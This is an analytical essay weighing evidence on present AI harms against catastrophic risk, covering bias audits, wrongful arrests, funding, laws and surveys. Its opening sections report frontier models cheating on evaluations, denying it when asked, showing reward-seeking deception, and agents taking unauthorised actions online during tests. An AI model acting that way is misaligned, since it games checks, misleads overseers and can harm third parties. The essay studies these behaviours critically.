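These figures are rough. Faisal's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large for such a margin to explain. All these systems are language models, so the spread also shows that frequent cheating isn't built into the technology. This helps critics who want companies to answer for their products, because a company whose agents cheat in half their runs can't excuse itself by saying that every company's agents do the same.

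The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Most of the five models wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected training methods were responsible.

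Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs, often by looking up a published solution. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 percent, though four of the models cheated more.

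The same audit supports the critics' complaints about benchmarks. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent once Kouremetis removed the passes that involved cheating. As a measure of skill, the higher figure is an overstatement of more than half.

### Staged scenes, human words and interested testers

Critics of these experiments object that researchers set up situations where misbehaviour is the easiest option, then express alarm when it happens. The honesty test is open to this objection, since the model couldn't both keep its promise and finish the job. Højmark and colleagues also label the transcripts they print as cherry-picked. Signs that it is being tested may also make a model behave better or worse than usual. Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preferences through training partly because models sometimes treated a preference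 stated in the prompt as a trap.

The objection rules out reading the 87 percent figure as a forecast. It is weaker against the comparison between the early and late versions, which faced the same scene. It barely applies to the cheating that Kouremetis found, because those tasks were designed to measure skill, not to tempt a model, and the cheating spoiled the measurement.

Critics can also fairly object to the vocabulary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the testing organisation METR, collects cases in which agents "deliberately" acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for "deception". One transcript from the late version of o3 contains the words "This is explicit deception", which a critic could call an echo of the many stories about lying machines in its training text. The main result doesn't rest on such remarks. A model trained on one set of documents produced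 a certain output 87 percent of the time, and a copy trained on the opposite set produced it 9 percent of the time. NIST, the American standards agency, describes cheating without much psychology, as systems finding and exploiting loopholes in the tasks people give them. The human words may mislead readers about what a model is like inside, but removing them wouldn't change the behaviour that was observed.

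Financial interests are harder to remove from these tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. OpenAI helped to run the experiment on its own model, and outsiders can't repeat it because they don't have the intermediate versions of o3. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes for a job with a developer, or for access to its next model, has a reason to judge it leniently. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) raises similar doubts about whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside testers will produce meaningful oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an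 AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both the science of evaluations and their independence.

These suspicions imply different biases in the findings. One should expect exaggerated findings if companies gain when their models look dangerous, as the hype claim holds, but flattering ones if testers want to please the companies, as Bak-Coleman argues. If Bak-Coleman is right, the 0.8 percent in Gray Swan's table is the figure to doubt, and models may cheat more than the tests suggest.

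The charge of self-interest is weakest against results that unconnected groups have obtained separately. University researchers did most of the work on Othello and orbits. A government institute, a security firm and a start-up have all found that released models cheat. The evidence that reward-seeking grew over o3's training requires much more trust in OpenAI and Apollo, though they found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The grader's average influence on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of that model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that rewarded cheating.

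### Meaning, and danger outside the tests

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to what people intend to communicate, so no probe can detect meaning in their sense. Even a perfect copy of an Othello board inside a network is not an intention to communicate. A critic can therefore accept every result here and still deny that a chatbot understands "Open the window!" But the critic can no longer infer from this that the model has no internal representation of anything, or that nothing in its training could push it towards results its makers didn't want.

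The tests also do not measure danger in the world, although some agents have acted outside the test environment while being tested. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had also taken unauthorised actions online.

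METR's list had reached 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both overstepping and concealment. Calculating a rate from that count would require knowing how many runs passed without incident. If Gray Swan's lowest rate held everywhere, a million runs a day would include 8,000 with cheating, and most of them might do no worse than delete a file that somebody needed. The harm from the others would depend on what users had given the models access to, which a cheating rate doesn't measure.

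## Audits and case records of harm from systems in use

The AI ethics critics base their priorities mainly on tests of products already on sale and on records of the people those products have hurt. One of the best-known tests began with portraits of politicians. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The error rates differed widely between groups:

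| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy of 88 to 94 percent hid these differences. Picture quality is unlikely to explain the gap. The African portraits tended to be poorer, but the pattern was much the same among South African members alone, whose photographs were as sharp as the Nordic ones. In that group, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. In a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points.

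*Gender Shades* tested systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Researchers often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which police use to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Buolamwini and Gebru left that task to future work, but they cited an earlier study in which systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30.

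### A health-care program that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care from nurses and doctors. The researchers had the program's inputs and outputs and the later medical records of the people it scored, which auditors rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, where a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

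The program didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. A score R is unbiased with respect to an outcome Y, in the sense the researchers used, if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With cost as Y, this was roughly true. With illness as Y, it was false, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute the difference to barriers such as transport, distrust and doctors' attitudes, which left Black patients with less care.

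In a simulation that swapped patients until those on either side of the threshold were equally sick, the Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No working program achieved the 46.5 percent, though people often quote it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 26.7 percent for the one that predicted chronic illness, nearly double the 14.1 percent for the one that predicted cost. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

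### Chatbots and voting rules

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The tools also failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

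NPR's report on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), includes Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

Other tests have produced different rates. Raters for AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) judged about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third were incomplete or outdated. The questions and standards differed, so these numbers don't form a trend. They also lack a baseline. A researcher quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) recommends comparing chatbots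 with search engines, which were never neutral or perfectly useful either. Nobody has counted how many people missed a vote because of a wrong answer.

### Accusations of benefit fraud

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by simple averaging, without machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office for each welfare recipient, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, the government assumed they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and told them to repay money they had been entitled to. Recipients then had to prove the government wrong, often with payslips from years before. The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion,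 claimed from some 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned about the averaging before it began, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a learning system was one cause among several. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay whole years of benefits over minor errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications from 2013 onwards and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave them no reason for the score. The harsh repayment rule came from officials' reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years, and not from the model. Investigators also pursued groups of parents because of the childcare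 agency they used. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Both scandals are strong evidence for the critics' view that people and institutions cause the harm, since ministers, officials and judges could have stopped it at several points. They are weaker evidence about artificial intelligence. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and its failure doesn't help predict what a language model will do.

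### Wrongful arrests

Face recognition software uses machine learning to compare a picture of a suspect with a database and return the closest candidates. Even a very accurate program can produce false leads. If it wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million licence photographs would still turn up about ten innocent people, and the culprit might not be in the database.

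The harm comes when police treat a possible face recognition match as the culprit. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. In Tennessee, marshals arrested a grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). A Kentucky detective had a man jailed for cheque fraud although the man hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026 because an uncorroborated match can't justify an arrest.

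The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) statement *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts Dillon among 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match. Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, had earlier counted seven. Most of the 15 are Black, though Dillon is white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. This pattern fits what testing has found about error rates, but it would also appear if police searched for Black suspects more often, and 15 cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

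The true number is probably higher, because innocent people who don't know that police used the software can't blame it for their arrest, and won't appear on the ACLU's list. Police in Miami ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, according to a summary of a *Washington Post* investigation in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Fewer than 7 percent of the defendants learned that the technology had played a part. No one knows how many guilty people the searches identified, or how many wrongful arrests police would have made by relying on eyewitnesses, who also sometimes pick out the wrong person.

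### The people who label the data

The Data Workers' Inquiry began in 2024 with DAIR among its backers. It asks people who label training data and moderate online content to investigate their own workplaces, and they publish the results as essays, films, podcasts and comics. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former moderator in Nairobi, interviewed colleagues who had screened graphic violence for Meta through a contractor. Gebrekidan describes lasting trauma and drug dependency among them.

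These accounts come from people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common such damage is. They are still valuable, because secrecy agreements discourage workers from speaking and workers may tell a colleague things they would never report in a manager's survey. A random sample of workers would give a rate, but the contractors hold the staff lists needed to draw one.

This harm can occur even when a system works as intended. A filter may successfully block violent images because people in Nairobi first looked at thousands of them.

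### Electricity and water

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the global total, and projected about 945 by 2030. It put their water consumption at roughly 560 billion litres a year, most of it at the power stations that supply them. Both figures cover everything data centres do, including email and video streaming, so AI accounts for only part. The burden is also very uneven, and global figures can hide strain on a local grid or reservoir. In Ireland, data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024.

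The energy and water used by a single query are more disputed. A widely quoted 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Shaolei Ren, an engineer who studies AI's water use, objected that Google had left out the water used to generate the electricity. Google's figures also exclude training the model, and the longest tasks may use far more than the median prompt.

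Both sides of this dispute can be right. At Google's figure, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.02 percent of what data centres used in 2024, so a person has little reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. But total electricity use can still grow as projected even if each prompt uses little, because companies are also building for training, video and agents that work for hours, and power grids have to supply all of it.

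### Systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI usually skip the question of whether a product works at all. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so it shouldn't be on the market. The paper cites a face recognition trial by New York's transit authority that reportedly had a 100 percent error rate and continued anyway. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

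To classify such failures, they went through a database of more than 800 AI controversies and picked out 283 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the causes into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face;
- engineering failures, including poor design and missing safety features;
- failures after release, when a system meets attacks or conditions its makers didn't foresee;
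- false or exaggerated claims by the seller.

Fairness researchers also face criticism. An audit of hiring software may check that it selects enough women and minorities without checking whether it can identify good employees, so software that picked applicants at random would pass.

Raji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They write that anyone who fears AI will work too well should accept that "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". The fear that AI will fail and the fear that it will work too well call for different precautions. A regulator can demand proof that a benefits program is accurate and withdraw the program if there is none, but a system that is dangerous because it is competent might pass every accuracy test.

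The argument was a useful corrective in 2022, but it is a weak reason to dismiss extinction risk. The researchers chose the 283 cases because something had failed, so the collection can't show how often AI as a whole fails. AI systems can also do well at some tasks and badly at others. The companies whose models now prove difficult theorems also sell chatbots that get registration deadlines wrong, and a mistake about a deadline in Michigan is little evidence about whether a model could break into a computer network.

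The health-care program is an awkward case for Raji and colleagues, who count hospital software that ranks healthier patients above sicker ones among the products that don't work. The program predicted cost well, as its makers had trained it to do, and it harmed patients because cost was the wrong target. Safety researchers worry about the same mistake in far more capable systems. Raji and colleagues call fears of misspecified objectives premature because, they argue, the industry can't yet make AI carry out whatever goal it states. In this case it had done so, with a modest program. But the program didn't resist correction, and changing the target removed most of the bias.

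### From past harm to future risk

Critics can show that these harms are real, and that institutions neglected them, without knowing how much harm there was in total. The jailing of one innocent person is enough to show that a police department should have checked an alibi. Lawyers had warned about Robodebt, and Florence, the Kentucky city whose detective made the cheque fraud arrest, already had a policy of treating a face match as only a lead.

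The total harm would be hard to calculate. Wrongful arrests, missed care, bad voting advice and litres of water have no common unit, and most of the counts lack a denominator. AI Democracy Projects contrasts the "spectacular hypothetical harms" that people write about with a steady build-up of small errors. Their combined effect might be enormous because so many people use chatbots, or slight if most users check the answers elsewhere.

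Ranking present harms against extinction also requires a probability of extinction, which audits don't provide. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, very crudely, that the chance of an AI disaster had been the same in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Even if that chance were as high as 53 percent a year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of no disaster in all four years. This is no reason to think the true figure is anywhere near 53 percent, but it shows how little such a short record can rule out, even if the systems weren't changing.

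Case records are even less useful for anticipating kinds of harm that haven't happened before. In the 1920s, refrigerators leaked gases that poisoned people in their homes. Manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which were not toxic, and anyone who judged them by the old injury reports would have considered them a great success. Those reports could not have revealed that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, which chemists worked out in 1974 from how the molecules behave in sunlight.

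## Experiments and attention data on whether extinction warnings distract

People who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms may mean any of three things:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Money and researchers.** Preventing extinction takes grants and careers that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
- **The political agenda.** Extinction pushes present harms out of hearings, summits and bills.

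Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 magazine essay, warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from problems such as mass surveillance. This warning combines claims about three groups, any one of which could be true without the others. A minister might drop a bill on discrimination after a briefing about superintelligence, while voters remained as worried about discrimination as before.

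### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

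Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant the impact would be. In Study 3, they gave all three ratings.

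The extinction headlines did what one would expect to people's views of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability of causing one by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time, and mostly they didn't:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
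|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses, since 69 tests of nonexistent effects would produce three or four results below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

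The drop in perceived impact in Study 2 is the one result that favours the critics. It was clearly significant before the adjustment and narrowly missed significance after it, so it shouldn't be dismissed. But it didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The published figures imply that Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's. The studies differed in that participants in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all. A plain average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which could be chance.

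The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write only that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The ratings also have a weakness: participants could give high marks to both kinds of risk, whereas a person with one evening to volunteer or one letter to write has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures, which come closer to a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. The impact scale also seems to measure something vaguer than size, since participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones.

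The experiments also could not remove what participants already knew. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of extinction headlines, so five more headlines may have had little effect. Still, if that year had drawn attention away from present harms, one would expect people to rate those harms low. But participants in Study 3 considered AI both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to do so.

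### Messages that move people to act

A test by people who want the public to worry more about AI suggests that extinction warnings are rather bad at getting attention compared with other messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages per theme. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

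The sponsor has an interest in the result. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and a third works for a campaign agency. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that laws prompted by concerns about chatbots and lost jobs will also reduce catastrophic risk. They are therefore less likely to have set out to discredit the extinction message, but they were looking for a campaign that works, not testing for distraction. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether reading about extinction made anyone care less about jobs.

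Their search data fit the ranking. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues call such data volatile and limited. But a present harm seems to have caught the public's attention and increased interest in regulation when two years of extinction warnings hadn't.

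### What happened after the warnings of 2023

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises. For each supposed effect of extinction warnings, such as higher investment or lawmakers' preoccupation with the future, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. For example, investment in AI did rise sharply after 2022, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings. They concede some trade-offs, because removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. At several points, the paper treats a lack of evidence for distraction as evidence against it.

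Part of their case comes from a 2023 review of laws, searches, followers and grants, posted on a forum for effective altruists. Its author had noticed that both sides argued without data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy, job losses and more distant dangers. Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the wave of extinction coverage that spring. In a statistical model of Google searches, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. The model found no clear effect for most topics.

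The review's author called each piece of evidence weak on its own, admitted that the search model must leave out other causes, and disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the safety side. The author also counted in the critics' favour that three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution. That may justify the programme, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and discrimination had to share one with other topics.

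### Grants

Since then both kinds of work have received more money, and safety has received far more of it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list for grant seekers and funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave about $400 million in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Its totals for all listed funders are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These are best guesses with some double counting, and "safety" is defined broadly, since the OpenAI Foundation's share also covers AI's effects on young people.

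On the other side, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025. They will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the shared fund, including $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a further $10 million to community-led projects.

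Humanity AI has pledged $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the bulletin expects safety funders to give in 2026. Other money also goes to present harms, so the true ratio is unknown, but critics are right that the imbalance is large. It amounts to diversion only if the safety money would have gone to present harms had nobody warned of extinction. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and without AI safety its money might well have gone to the others. Diversion is more plausible at a foundation that already had a technology programme and changed its priorities, but the ten foundations behind Humanity AI seem to have shifted towards present harms.

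Much larger sums are coming from the AI companies. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. Anthropic says its safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and it names AI's effects on the labour market as one possible use of the fund. If the fund is used that way, work on present harms could get more money than ever, and the money would come from the donors the critics trust least. The critics would then be objecting to who decides how the money is spent, which is a different complaint from saying that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

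Researchers are harder to track than money. A doctoral student can write only one thesis, so a well-paid safety fellowship might draw someone away from work on wrongful arrests, but it might instead draw them away from a job in advertising. Asking grant recipients what they would otherwise have done would give at least a rough idea of how often each happens.

### Laws

American states offer the best recent evidence about the political agenda. Researchers at New York University counted 109 new AI laws and 28 on data centres by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Few of these laws are aimed at the most powerful models. Only California, New York and Illinois had enacted general oversight of such models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), while twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing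 conversations with users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, say these laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect minors, have a procedure for users in crisis, and not pass a bot off as a licensed professional. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced this year.

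These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms in general. They fit better with the narrower complaint that the warnings draw attention away from some of those harms. Protecting children from chatbots is only one part of the critics' agenda, and broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have done worse. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that legislators now prefer bills on particular uses, such as chatbots, health and pricing, to comprehensive ones, and that they are paying more attention to frontier models.

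Connecticut looks like the critics' best example of extinction warnings drawing attention away from present harms. In 2026, the state passed a law that regulates frontier developers and adds rules for chatbots and young people, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) recounts. On paper, this narrower law addresses extinction risk instead of the discrimination covered by earlier proposals for a comprehensive law on developers and users of AI. But those proposals had already failed twice, and the rules for chatbots and young people also address a present harm. New York has a frontier law, and its Senate still passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination that would require independent audits.

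Discrimination laws may also stall for other reasons. President Trump warned states against regulating AI at all, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports, and his administration set up a task force to challenge their laws in court. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda before the extinction warnings of 2023, found that advocates of AI ethics had won much attention in policy debate but only partial success, because officials added ethics to a traditional strategy of innovation and competition. That strategy and the companies that benefit from it are probably better places to start looking for the cause than Hinton's warnings.

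### Ministers, funders and editors

Critics can accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found and still reply that they worry most about the fairly small number of ministers, foundation officers and editors who decide what gets a hearing, a grant or a front page. Unlike the survey participants, who read five headlines and filled in a form, these people sit through months of briefings, dinners and conferences, often with people whose job is to persuade them, and their time is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

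*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is close to the safety movement, will fund newsrooms' coverage of AI until the end of 2027. The grants might produce more stories about extinction, or more AI stories of every kind. Luccioni and LaCroix cite six headlines about catastrophe as examples of how prominent the subject has become, but six headlines aren't enough to determine what share of coverage it takes up or what it replaced. To test whether the grants displace other coverage, one could compare newsrooms that narrowly won a Tarbell grant with those that narrowly missed one, counting their stories about discrimination and surveillance before and after.

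A method for testing this on politicians already exists. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to e-mail all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Legislators who received a story, such as one about the arrest of Robert Williams, were 30 percent more likely to engage than those who received only basic information about the think tank. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information, and ethical themes drew as much as economic ones.

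That experiment didn't test distraction, but a slightly modified version could. Half the legislators would receive a briefing on extinction, and the other half an equally long briefing on an AI topic unrelated to risk. A week later, all of them would get the same invitation to a session on wrongful arrests. If 5 percent of the second group clicked on the invitation, the experiment could reliably detect a click rate about one and a half percentage points lower in the first group. Because colleagues talk, assigning whole chambers rather than individuals would be safer, though the results would be less precise.

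A click takes little effort, so the researchers should also track the bills each group sponsors over the next session, and repeat the briefings often enough to resemble real lobbying. A fall in bills on discrimination or surveillance among legislators briefed on extinction would be the first direct evidence that the warnings displace present harms from the political agenda. A rise would mean that the warnings critics object to had helped their cause.

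## Surveys and publication records on whether the two camps exist

The distraction claim assumes that there are two camps, each with its own set of beliefs. The critics' five beliefs appear together in the books, essays and podcasts of Bender, Hanna and Gebru, but these are only a few prominent people. Finding out whether researchers in general also hold these beliefs together requires asking the same people about all five and checking whether those who hold one are more likely to hold the others.

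Separate percentages for each belief can't show whether people hold the five beliefs as a package. If half of a group doubts AGI and half thinks extinction warnings are hype, the two halves could be the same people or have nobody in common. If half the group held each of the five beliefs and the beliefs were unrelated, only one person in 32 would hold all five. If the beliefs came as a package, that share would be much larger.

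Some beliefs would go together because one supports another. For example, denying that language models have aims supports the distraction claim. But the belief that corporate power is the root problem and the belief that language models lack understanding don't support each other, so a correlation between them would be stronger evidence of a shared background.

Separate conferences are weaker evidence. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists go to different meetings without disagreeing about medicine.

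### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and looked at which answers went together. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

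These are clusters of statements, and they don't sort people neatly into two groups. Field links two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25, so one answer may account for as little as 6 percent of the variation in the other. According to the abstract, 78 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the results table has 77). Yet 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is a sensible position that belongs to neither cluster.

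The way Field recruited respondents also makes the clusters look tighter than they are. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it, but their answers were extreme. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. The gap between this handful and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.15 between that statement and the one about turning AIs off, which is too small to explain the clusters.

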